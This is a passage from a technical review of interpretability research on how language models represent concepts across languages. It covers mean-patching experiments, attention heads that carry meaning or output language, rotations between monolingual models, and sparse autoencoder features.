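The argument for H1 has four premises:

1. The patch at the word gives the model the state it uses for translation.
2. If the model binds each concept to a language, a mean over languages should be hard to use, and translation should get worse.
3. Translation got better.
4. Either H1 or H2 is true.

It follows that H1 is true. The first premise is well supported, since patching at the word changes LEMON to BOOK, but the replacement may be incomplete. When Körner and colleagues used source and receiving prompts with the same two languages and changed only the concept, accuracy was equal to or below that of ordinary translation, particularly for languages with less training data. They infer that some information from the receiving prompt remains after the patch. That information would make the model less likely to output BOOK, so it does not explain why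 patching in the mean succeeds.

The second premise is more doubtful. In the example where averaging erased BOOK, the binding was total, and German and Russian used the same coordinate in opposite ways. A model could instead have a common component for each concept plus an adjustment for each combination of concept and language:

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + b_{C,\ell}.$$

Let "Buch" be $(5, 4)$ and "книга" $(1, -2)$, with LEMON at $(-5, 4)$ in German and $(-1, -2)$ in Russian. These states are not identical in the sense defined above. Going from German to Russian shifts BOOK by $(-4, -6)$ but LEMON by $(4, -6)$, so no fixed language part accounts for both. Yet the mean for BOOK is $(3, 1)$, the same as under H1, because the adjustments, which are the only difference between the two cases, cancel. With more dimensions the cancellation need not be exact. If the adjustments for five languages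 are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their mean is about 45% as long as each one ($1/\sqrt{5}$).

Language models mix common and bound components when representing grammar. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) separates the hidden states of words into a part for the word itself, a part for its grammatical class and an interaction between the two. The word accounted for 19–38% of the variation between tokens, the class for 1–3% and the interaction for 2–8%, with the rest due to context. The interaction increased in deeper layers. These results show that a strong common component can coexist with binding, but they don't measure the corresponding interaction for languages.

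Even completely bound representations might survive averaging if each language used different directions. An attention head copies information linearly once its attention weights are fixed. It would therefore carry a weak version of each language's word, such as German "Buch" or Dutch "boek", from a mean of five states to the last position. If each word activated its own mechanism for translation into Chinese, all five would favour 书 and could reinforce one another. Dumas and colleagues expected the five to interfere. That may be right, because the later layers are not linear, but H2 alone does not imply interference.

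The fourth premise is also too restrictive, because partial binding is neither H1 nor H2. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways. Their results are strong evidence against a model in which the same directions mean incompatible things in different languages. The results also show that a blend of languages is a usable substitute for a single one, but they do not establish that the states are identical.

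*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared sentence representations in Llama 3 8B across five languages and found some evidence that they converge only partly. Each language had its own region in the early layers, and the regions moved closer together towards the middle layers, but Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with the others. Separate regions don't rule out identical concept representations, because a fixed language component would shift all the concepts in a language by the same amount. Testing whether the concept representations are identical would require checking whether a single shift takes every Japanese state to its English counterpart.

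The mean patch does not test whether the model's concept representations are language-neutral either. If Llama 2's state for every noun were English-like, the average would be English-like too, and all the results would be the same.

### Does the improvement require a majority vote?

Dumas and colleagues compare the benefit of averaging to majority voting, in which several languages outweigh an error in one, and they argue that this makes sense only under H1. But averaging can help even when there are no errors to correct. In the first numerical example, the German and Russian states both had the right concept coordinate, and averaging made the concept more prominent because the language parts partly cancelled.

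The mean might also have done better because it included one particularly good state. The researchers compared it with a single German-to-Italian source, so the Spanish or Chinese source might have done equally well alone. Körner and colleagues tested a single source prompt that asked the model to copy an English word. With English output, this source did best early in training, although the many-language mean was not far behind. With Chinese or Russian output, it did as well as the mean or worse. A single language that the model knows well can therefore provide much of the benefit of averaging, but for some outputs using several languages still helps.

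Averaging can also change which meaning of a word the model chooses. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Körner and colleagues found that EuroLLM could translate it as "avocado" in an ordinary prompt but as "attorney" after a mean patch, because the other languages use different words for the two meanings. Here the averaging settles which concept the French word refers to. Such cases raise the score without showing that the model has become better at translating a concept it had already identified.

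Qian and Scherrer's result is another reason not to infer from a better score that averaging reinforced a shared concept. They averaged last-position states from translations of many different sentences, which had no common content to reinforce. On chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, the average in a late layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B scored almost 5 points higher than the state for the matching sentence. A learned measure of translation quality showed no such advantage, so they attribute the difference to wording.

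### Abstract words and words without a translation

Dumas and colleagues tested picturable nouns. Körner and colleagues used a broader set of 398 concepts, including abstract ones such as CULTURE and TRIUMPH, so the mean patch is not limited to objects like books and lemons. The set still contained only nouns, partly because earlier research had found that function words, such as articles and prepositions, are often specific to a language.

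With English output, the patched model also made more errors on rare words than on common ones, and it almost never translated some rare words correctly. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, patching produced more errors than ordinary translation. Körner and colleagues suggest that the model aligns rare concepts poorly across languages. If so, its states may be largely interchangeable between languages for common nouns but less so for rare ones.

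Averaging would not work for "Waldeinsamkeit", because it has no equivalents in other languages to average over. A researcher could instead copy the state for the German word into a French definition prompt and see whether the model describes the feeling of being alone in the woods. A good description would show that the model can express the concept in a language that has no word for it, which would be hard to explain if the model only mapped German words to French ones.

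## What the patched translations get right and wrong

A mean patch can raise the probability of the right word without making the model better at translating. To find out why the scores rose, Körner and colleagues read the patched model's answers and asked native speakers to label its mistakes. Some of the apparent gains came from the model choosing a different meaning of an ambiguous word, or translating a word it would otherwise have copied.

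### Scoring whole words

The nouns came from Multi-SimLex, a dataset of words that people translated into 13 languages. Körner and colleagues formed 256 pairs of source and receiving concepts in which the two concepts shared no word in any language they studied. Every source prompt used the same concepts in its five worked examples, so the prompts that contributed to one mean differed only in language.

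Whole-word scoring catches mistakes that scoring only the first token would miss, such as "organizer" in place of "organ". It also rejects some good answers, because the dataset usually has one expected word per concept. The team tried adding synonyms from BabelNet, as Dumas and colleagues had done, but the lists were too broad. The one for ACID included many street names for LSD. Without synonyms, "woman" is scored as a wrong translation of French "femme" because the expected word is "wife". A patch can therefore raise accuracy by changing the model's answer from one valid translation to another.

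### Three kinds of patch and a baseline

In one example, the receiving prompt is set up to translate "triomphe" into English, and the patch should make the model write "curtain" instead. Körner and colleagues replaced the states at the last token of "triomphe" from layer 10 onwards. They tried three sources for the replacement states and compared the results with ordinary translation.

| Condition | Where the state for CURTAIN comes from | What the comparison isolates |
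| --- | --- | --- |
| Other languages | A mean over prompts such as Finnish to Polish ("verho") and Polish to Spanish ("zasłona") | Whether the model can use a concept assembled from languages outside the receiving prompt |
| English copying | One prompt that asks the model to repeat "curtain" | Whether a single well-learned language does as well as the mean |
| Same language pair | One French-to-English prompt for "rideau" | What the patch costs when only the concept changes |
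| No patch | None: the model translates "rideau" into English normally | How well the model does unaided |

The number of prompts in the mean depends on the receiving languages. It falls from 42 to 30 when the output language is Chinese instead of English, because the mean then also excludes Chinese.

With 256 test items, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between conditions on a single language pair mean little. The evidence comes from patterns that recur across many pairs.

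### Why a patch from the same languages can hurt

When the source and receiving prompts share both languages, Körner and colleagues blame the poor results on traces of the original word. These traces could survive in at least two places. The first layers process "triomphe" before the patch begins, and their attention heads may already have moved some information about it to later positions. Also, if the model splits "triomphe" into several tokens, the patch replaces only the last token's states. The later layers may therefore receive a weak signal for TRIUMPH alongside a stronger one for CURTAIN, whereas an unpatched run on "rideau" has no competing signal from "triomphe".

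The many-language mean is subject to the same competition, yet it matched or beat ordinary, unpatched translation for most language pairs. Its benefit must have at least offset the damage done by patching, so comparing it only with unpatched translation may understate that benefit.

### Output languages and rare words

Patching helped most when the output was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian. English made up half of EuroLLM's training data for the first 90% of training, compared with 3–4% for Chinese and 2–3% for Russian. Körner and colleagues suggest that the gains reflect how well the model connects its shared concepts to each output language.

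The input language mattered much less after patching than in ordinary translation, as expected if the patch replaces the model's representation of the input word. The extreme case is Swahili, which EuroLLM was not trained on and largely fails to translate. A patch from languages it was trained on can therefore beat the unpatched baseline even if the model has learned no Swahili.

Patched translations into Chinese and Russian were never more accurate than the model's ordinary translations from English. This suggests that the gains from patching come mainly from giving the model a clearer indication of what to express, rather than from improving its ability to express it.

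The patched model more often wrote the exact word that the dataset expected when the English word was common. The link between rare words and mistakes was much weaker in ordinary translation.

Körner and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and found that patching from other languages was already competitive with ordinary translation in the early ones.

### How the wrong answers are wrong

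One native speaker of each output language labelled the answers the model gave after a many-language patch. The labels covered all the concepts for English and Chinese, and 111 of them for Russian.

| Kind of answer | Expected word | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | poverty | poverty |
| Synonym | outlander | foreigner |
| One grammatical difference | actor | actress |
| Broader term | liquor | drink |
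| Narrower term | insect | honeybee |
| Another member of the same category | skirt | dress |
| Untranslated | culture | cultura |
| Related idea | archer | arrow |
| Wrong | aunt | sheep |

Körner and colleagues count exact matches and synonyms as correct, and answers with any other label except "wrong" as partially correct. Partially correct answers outnumbered wrong ones in every language setting. Broader terms were more common than narrower ones, and other members of the same category were also frequent. Grammatical differences made up a larger share of the errors in Russian, which has more word forms than English or Chinese.

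The answer "dress" for SKIRT suggests that the averaged state encoded a piece of clothing but not which one. Scoring only the first token would count this answer and "sheep" for AUNT as equally wrong. But partially correct answers vary widely. "Cultura" has the right meaning in the wrong language, while "arrow" is a different concept that is related to ARCHER only by topic.

The three annotators agreed fairly well when they labelled the same 120 English answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample left out exact matches and included only 20 plainly wrong answers, so most of the answers were harder to judge. However, the annotators did not label ordinary translations in the same way, so their labels cannot show whether near misses are more common with a patch than without one.

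### Choosing another sense, or no longer copying

Patching also changed EuroLLM's translation of Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", a switch like the one from "avocado" to "attorney" for French "avocat". Both "morning" and "tomorrow" are correct translations of "mañana" in isolation.

The patched run had information that the unpatched run lacked. The human translators had chosen the "lawyer" meaning of "avocat" when they translated it with words such as Spanish "abogado" and Chinese 律师, and the model got that information only through the patch.

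The other change concerns words that are spelled the same in two languages but have different meanings. French "tour" can mean "tower", and EuroLLM copied it into English as "tour" until the patch made it write "tower". It also copied "coin", which is French for "corner", and "course", for which the dataset expected "racing". Copying is not always a mistake, as with French "balustrade", which is also an English word, although the dataset expected "rail".

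The prompts may encourage this. In one French-to-English prompt that Körner and colleagues print, three of the five worked examples are "animal", "base" and "cage", which are spelled the same in both languages. A model could learn from these examples that copying is often right. The mean of the states for "torre", "башня" and 塔 includes no state for the string "tour", so later layers should be much less likely to copy it.

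In the "tour" case, the unpatched answer was wrong and the patch corrected it. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the patched model has a better representation of TOWER. The model may already have had a good one but copied the word instead of translating it. A prompt with fewer identical pairs might also have prevented the copying.

### What remains of the improvement

Sense selection and copying explain some of the total gain but may not explain all of it, and Körner and colleagues do not report how much comes from them.

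Sense selection could also explain part of the original result in Llama 2. German "Schloss" means both "castle" and "lock". A state from a single German prompt may leave both meanings open, while a mean that includes Spanish "castillo" favours CASTLE. This would explain why Dumas and colleagues saw no gain from averaging five prompts with the same German word, since all five share any ambiguity. Copying look-alikes is a less likely explanation for the Llama 2 result, because the receiving prompt was for translation from French into Chinese, and the two languages use different scripts.

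The causal result still holds, because an ambiguous word or a false friend in the baseline cannot explain how states from Finnish, Polish and Russian prompts lead to the English word "curtain". The model expressed a concept other than the one in the receiving prompt, in an output language that the mean did not include.

Sense selection gives some support to the claim that languages share usable information about a concept. For the patched model to output "attorney", the states for "abogado" and 律师 must have something in common that the model can use to produce English. If the two words were unrelated vectors, averaging would not favor one meaning of "avocat" over another. However, sense selection also weakens the claim that averaging produces a better translator.

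### Patching between models that learned one language each

EuroLLM was trained on its languages together, with data that included translated texts. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines whether states can also be moved between models trained on no common language. It reports an early stage of Zhou and colleagues' work on rotated states.

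The models were from the *Goldfish* family (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which spans 350 languages. Each model covers one language and has its own vocabulary and parameters. The largest ones share the same training settings and the same design, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Each of these was trained on at most 1 gigabyte of text, adjusted because some scripts need more bytes for the same content.

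The workshop paper reports that unaltered states from one language's model pushed another model's predictions in the direction the states' meaning would suggest, most strongly in early and intermediate layers. It concludes that the models learn "partially compatible" representations of concepts, even though nothing in their training required them to use the same axes.

The full study makes that result doubtful, because in its test on countries and capitals unaltered states did worse than random vectors. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the foreign state carries an organised signal, but the receiving model reads it along the wrong axes. A separate test on translated sentences is consistent with this. Searching for the nearest state in the other model found the right translation 0.2% of the time without any mapping and 88.7% of the time after a rotation.

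The rotation is the matrix $W$ that solves

$$\min_{W^\top W = I} \; \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are states for the same sentences in the two models. The constraint means that $W$ preserves all lengths and angles. It can turn one model's whole arrangement of states to face the same way as the other's, but it cannot bring two distant concepts together or separate two that coincide. If the rotated states fit, the two models must already have arranged them in a similar way. The information about which way to turn came from translations, however, so the models did not arrive at interchangeable states by themselves.

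The same rotations, fitted on sentences, worked for other facts too. Zhou and colleagues tested seven relations by patching between English and German models. They always started the patch at layer 2 and again counted any rise in the probability of the source prompt's answer as a success.

| Relation | German model's own states | Rotated English states | Random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
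| Country to capital | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work to author | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |

Rotated states also beat random ones for composers and inventors, but with only 56 combinations each, the difference could be chance. The rate for capitals is lower than the 85% the group reports in its main comparison, where it chose the best starting layer for each language. The results for continents show that 50% is not a natural chance level for this measure, so the comparison with random vectors matters more than the raw rate.

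A state could also score well on this measure while containing only part of the concept. If the rotated state for FRANCE encoded only "a European country", it could still raise the probability of "Paris" in a prompt about Japan, though it would raise "Rome" and "Madrid" as well. The results show that something relevant to the fact crosses from one model to the other, but not that the whole concept of France does.

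### Shared concepts or similar training?

The Goldfish models might arrange their states similarly because they share a design and training procedure, whatever their texts are about. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five models of about a billion parameters each, which different groups built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. They used centered kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the pattern of similarities among sentences in one model matches that in another. In the last layer, translated sentences scored 0.71 on average and mismatched ones 0.18, so models can show this similarity without sharing an architecture.

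English text mixed into the non-English training sets is also an unlikely cause. In samples from the nine main Goldfish languages, at most 0.1% of the lines in those sets were English.

The remaining explanation is the content of the texts. French and German writers describe many of the same countries, animals and events, so a model that learns which things occur together may arrive at a similar arrangement in either language. This is a limited form of shared concept, because the models share the pattern of relations among their states, not the states themselves. Grammar also seems to contribute. Across 36 language pairs, the more two languages differed in syntax, the less similar their models were (rank correlation −0.64). Translations also tend to match in length, names and numbers, which could raise the score without any deeper agreement about meaning.

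Models can have similar results in the final layer even if their earlier processing differs. Zhou and colleagues compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, another group's English model of the same width and depth. The two were most alike at the beginning and end and less alike in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for shared concepts in multilingual models.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, connected parts of different neural networks and found that even clustered random noise could feed successfully into an image classifier. A working connection therefore does not show that both sides represent the same information. This objection applies less to the rotation than it would to a flexible connection trained for the task, because the rotation preserves the original geometry and Zhou and colleagues fitted it without using the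 capital-city prompts. But Zhou and colleagues patched only between Goldfish models. For models with different designs, the evidence is still only a similarity score, which does not test whether one model can use the other's states.

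## Attention heads that carry the meaning and heads that carry the language

Copying a hidden state transfers all the information at that position, but patching attention heads allows finer changes. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer, and a researcher can replace the outputs of a few and leave the rest of the residual stream at that position alone. If some heads carry the concept BOOK and others carry the instruction to write Chinese, the researcher should be able to change either one separately, even if both reach the last position in the same layers.

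### Finding heads that copy whole words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) begins with copying rather than translation. Earlier research had found induction heads, which help a model repeat text one token at a time. If a prompt contains the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing" and later reaches "w" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes the model more likely to predict "ax" next. Copying token by token can't be enough for translation, because French "pommes de terre" and English "potatoes" don't match token by token. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy a word as a unit, which they call concept induction heads.

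Their test relies on words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", a kind of bird:

1. The clean prompt has a string of random tokens ending in "bar", followed by "waxwing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.
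3. The researchers take one head's output at the second "bar" in the clean run and put it into the corrupted run at the same place.
4. They measure how much the patch raises the probability of "ax" at the next position, after "w".

The concept-copying score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the average rise over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of 1,024 names and other multi-token expressions:

$$\text{score}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched run}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted run})\Big],$$

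where $c_2$ is the second token of $c$. At "bar", the next token to write is "w". A head that copies single tokens would supply only "w", which the corrupted prompt contains anyway. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head must have written something about the rest of the word before the word began, and later layers must have retrieved it one position further on. A representation of the whole word would have this effect.

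A head that copies short runs of tokens regardless of meaning would do the same. Feucht and colleagues repeated the test with random tokens in place of words. In all four models they studied, the largest effect on the second token was at most a third as large as it was with words.

The score is useful mainly for ranking heads, because each head's effect is tiny. The top head in Llama 2 7B, in layer 14, raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times the effect of the next head. Stronger evidence comes from removing or patching many of the heads together.

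The attention patterns of concept induction heads are consistent with copying whole words. Llama 2 splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to repeat the word, token induction heads attend to "window", while concept induction heads attend to "ane", the last token and the only one whose representation can encode the whole word.

### What fails without these heads

To test what the model needs the heads for, Feucht and colleagues gave it a numbered list of ten words and the start of a matching list, for example ten French words and nine English translations. The model had to supply the tenth item. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads, at every position, with each head's average output on unrelated documents. In Llama 2 7B, the results depended on which heads they removed:

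| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Finding a synonym requires the meaning of a word but no change of language, so the concept induction heads do more than translate. The model can still copy ordinary English words when either the concept or the token induction heads are removed, because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama 2 began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat, for example changing "in many cases" to "many times".

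The separation is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2 7B, removing concept induction heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia 6.9B, removing token induction heads made the model worse at translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on far less text than the other models.

A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), provides evidence without patching. It adds the weights that determine what each of the top 80 concept induction heads writes into the stream to form one matrix. It then multiplies hidden states for single words by this matrix and tests sums such as Athens − Greece + China. The word nearest the result was correct (Beijing, in this example) in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for unaltered hidden states. For changes of form, such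 as "code" to "coding", a matrix built from token induction heads generally worked better. This supports the claim that the concept heads extract meaning, but it gives little evidence about whether that meaning is independent of language, because most of the test words were English.

### Changing the word, or only its language

Feucht and colleagues used the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues. In their example, the source prompt asks for Spanish "niño" ("child") in Italian, and the receiving prompt asks for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. They copied the outputs of the concept induction heads at the last position from the source prompt into the receiving prompt, and repeated the patch for each new token. The model wrote 孩子, the Chinese for "child". The effect was strongest when they patched about 80 heads, the same number at which the removal experiments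 best separated translation from nonsense copying.

Patching the whole state at the last position never gave this combination, because it carried over the source prompt's output language along with the concept. The concept induction heads bring the word to the same position without the output language.

Function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's worked examples demonstrate, gave the opposite result. Feucht and colleagues patched these outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

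Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation. The classic cases are reading disorders. Some patients with brain injuries read CANARY as "parrot", so they can access the meaning but not the exact word, while others can read only by sounding words out.

A double dissociation rules out an explanation that a layer sweep leaves open. Suppose that the last position in the source run contains one fused instruction, "write *libro*", which gets stronger with depth. Let $s$ be its strength, and suppose that a weak dose is enough to change the language while changing the word takes more. With thresholds $t_L < t_C$, the patched answer would be

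$$
\begin{cases}
\text{LEMON in Chinese} & s < t_L\\
\text{LEMON in Italian} & t_L \le s < t_C\\
\text{BOOK in Italian} & s \ge t_C
\end{cases}
$$

These are the answers that Dumas and colleagues saw, in the same order, even though the concept and the language are not separable here. But no value of $s$ yields BOOK in Chinese, because the language changes before the word does as $s$ increases. The concept induction heads do produce BOOK in Chinese. Dumas and colleagues had also produced it by patching at the word to be translated, but their experiment compares two positions in the prompt, whereas both sets of heads act at the last position.

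### Two weaknesses in the pair of results

The evidence for the two halves of the dissociation comes from different prompts. When Feucht and colleagues patched the function-vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model did not switch to Italian. They patched concept induction heads in three combinations of languages, and the patch worked least well from French–English into German–Russian, where the function-vector patch worked best. A convincing double dissociation would show both effects at full strength in the same pair of prompts.

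The switch to English is also the easiest one to get from Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English. The patch may have transferred the instruction to write English, or it may have only erased the instruction to write Russian, so that the model defaulted to English. A switch to Italian would have distinguished these possibilities.

The other weakness is that the two sets of heads overlap. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the top concept induction head is also the top function-vector head by a large margin. This overlap undermines the idea that the two mechanisms are separate, but it does not explain why the two patches give opposite results. A shared head that carried both word and language would push the two patches towards the same answer, so the difference must come from the other heads in each set. Patching only the heads unique to each set would show whether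 the shared head matters.

Removing the function-vector heads impairs translation, synonyms and antonyms similarly to removing the concept induction heads, because these tasks require both the word and the operation to apply to it. Removal therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds of heads here.

### Do function-vector heads carry a language or a task?

The failure to produce Italian makes more sense if function vectors mostly encode "translate" and only weakly encode the output language. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish examples, then added each one while the model processed a single English word with no examples. In three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, a vector from one translation direction improved the rank of the correct translation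 in all ten languages they tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for every direction.

A better rank is a modest improvement, since a rise from 10,000th place to 5,000th would count. The gains were also uneven. For "password", one vector raised the probability of Spanish "contraseña" in Llama 3.2 3B by 0.214, but raised the probability of Chinese 密码 by only 0.005.

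The way researchers select function-vector heads may partly explain this. They compare prompts that have correct examples with prompts in which the same answers are shuffled, so that "dog" might appear beside the French for "loan". A head scores highly if its average output from the correct prompts restores the right answer in the shuffled ones. Because both kinds of prompt show French answers, a head that carries only "write French" would make little difference and get a low score. The method therefore favours heads that carry the relation between each word and its answer, and finds the output language only where those heads also carry it.

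If this is right, patching these heads between two translation prompts should often change little, because both prompts already require translation. Finding the language heads requires a comparison in which the language changes.

### Separate heads in sentence translation

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, made that comparison for whole sentences, in 20 translation directions between English and ten other languages. They corrupted the worked examples in two ways, either putting each correct translation in a randomly chosen wrong language or pairing each source sentence with an unrelated sentence in the right language. Heads that repair the first corruption are language heads, and heads that repair the second are translation heads.

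In Gemma 3 12B, only 5 to 10 heads stood out for meaning and 5 to 10 for language, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. The top 5% of heads for meaning and the top 5% for language had a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number on at least one list) of 0.13, so about 23% of each list also appeared on the other. The sets are mostly disjoint, as Lasnier and colleagues say, but they overlap more than two lists chosen at random, which would share only about 5% of their heads.

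They then averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts and added these averages to a run that contained only the sentence to translate, with no examples or instructions. Steering about 1% of the heads of each type produced translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction, but steering only one type did not.

Combining a language vector from one translation direction with a translation vector from another worked about as well as using a pair from the same direction, except for Wolof, which the model writes poorly. Language vectors from two directions were similar mainly when the output language was the same, while translation vectors were similar across directions. Decoding a language vector into words gave tokens such as "Québec" and "France" for French and "Kenya" and "Tanzania" for Swahili.

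This is stronger evidence for heads that carry the output language than the switch from Russian to English, because the steered models wrote in languages other than their default. The translation heads differ from concept induction heads because their vectors are averages over many different sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of any one sentence. The vectors carry the requirement that the output mean the same as the input, which is closer to what Laiyk and colleagues found in function vectors.

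Removing heads confirmed that English is a special case. Without 1% of its language heads, Gemma no longer kept to the required language when it translated out of English, and it mixed several languages within a sentence, but it still wrote English when it translated into English. Lasnier and colleagues infer that English is a strong default, which the language heads must override. Removing translation heads made the model repeat the source sentence or translate it badly. A repeated English sentence is also in the wrong language, so removal separates the two functions less cleanly than steering does.

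*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar division by examining what important heads attend to in translation between Chinese and English. Source heads attend mainly to the text to be translated, while indicator heads attend to labels such as "English" or "中文" and to the colons that follow. Attention patterns alone do not show what a head contributes, but Lasnier and colleagues tested the heads that this work had ranked highest in Llama 2 7B. Four of the top five were language heads and the eighth was a translation head, but the top-ranked head had almost no effect, so the two methods agree only in part.

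### Output-language heads in ordinary text

All these prompts ask for a translation, so the language heads might work only when labels or examples in the prompt specify a language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) looks for these heads in ordinary text. It uses the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of French as well as English.

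They took 1,000 English passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. A model that reads the first part in French should continue in French, but they ran each model on the English version and replaced one head's output with its average over all the French openings. They scored each head by how much this raised the log probability of the first token of the French continuation. Because the openings are translations of one another and the average covers 1,000 topics, the patch mostly adds information about the language.

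At most ten heads stood out in any model, and many of them were the same for all four languages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, any two languages shared between five and eight of their top ten heads, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. In all three model sizes, any two languages shared at least three. The strongest heads for French in the 8-billion-parameter model included one in layer 27 and two in layer 30.

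So these models use the same heads for French and German. Each head's output changes with the language, as one would expect of a component that reads the language of the context and passes it on. The four languages are closely related and use the same alphabet, so the evidence that heads are shared more widely comes from *Translation Heads*, which includes Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

This experiment identifies heads that affect the language, but it doesn't test whether they preserve the meaning. A patch that made every French word more likely would score well even if the model's output no longer fit the passage.

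Removing some of these heads made German text harder for the models to predict than removing random heads did, but it hardly affected French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the French training data, which may have made French a default language for Gaperon, much as English is for Gemma.

Layers 27 and 30 are late compared with layer 12, where the output language became transferable in Llama 2, but the models and tasks differ, and a head can act on a choice that earlier layers have already made. Late language heads also appear when the concept comes from a picture. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Heads that read the image return the same concept whatever the language of the question. A few heads in the late layers then supply the language, and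 the last feed-forward networks turn the concept into a word. Because the concept starts as a picture, this removes the worry that the copied information is a Spanish or German word that later layers translate.

### Word order as a separate part of the language

The "language" in these experiments may itself have parts, such as word order and vocabulary. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes patches between prompts whose output languages differ in word order. The receiving prompt asks for "green car" in French, where the noun comes first ("voiture verte"), and the source prompt asks for "red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first ("rode stoel"). When the researchers patched layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, the most likely next word became "verte", which is French but follows Dutch word order. The answer switched to Dutch only with patches from layer 17 onward, and the concept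 changed from layer 19 onward.

Within layer 14, individual heads raised the probability of the Dutch word order without favouring Dutch words. The same was true in Aya Expanse 8B, but in the smaller mGPT the most sensitive head seemed to respond to the language as well. The effects on word order alone were generally modest. Because the test covers only the next word, it can't distinguish a plan for the whole phrase from a simpler signal that an adjective comes next.

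## Changing the operation, the word and the language separately

Patching a head moves everything the head writes, and in Llama 2 the same head ranked first for carrying both concepts and tasks. Individual neurons also mix unrelated information. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Researchers therefore train a second network to find features, which are units that each have a single meaning, and intervene on those.

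### Splitting a hidden state into features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + \varepsilon(h).$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the part the sum does not reproduce. Training penalises large errors and large total activity, so most features are zero for any given token. According to Qian and Scherrer, a few hundred are typically active out of tens or hundreds of thousands. A researcher labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which might, for example, all contain past-tense verbs.

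To change feature $i$, the researcher replaces its activation $f_i$ with a chosen value $f_i'$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h + (f_i' - f_i)\,v_i.$$

Setting $f_i'$ to zero switches the feature off. To replace one feature with another, the researcher lowers the first and raises the second. Both are forms of steering that use directions from the autoencoder.

Keeping the error $\varepsilon$ in place prevents the autoencoder's imperfections from damaging the state during the intervention. But the error has no labels, so researchers cannot switch off a concept stored there. If a model still writes plurals after a researcher removes the plural feature, the error may contain a second copy of the information.

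One way to judge the size of the problem is to run the model on the reconstruction without the error and score how well it predicts text. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as with the original state, and 0 means it does as badly as with the state set to zero. Brinkmann and colleagues' autoencoder for Llama 3 8B scored 0.93 on English and French, 0.85 on Turkish and 0.81 on Chinese. Its features therefore leave out more of what the model uses for Chinese than for English.

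### Tracing a computation through a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes the state at one layer but not how one feature leads to another. To trace those links, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's feed-forward networks. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the original networks gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret.

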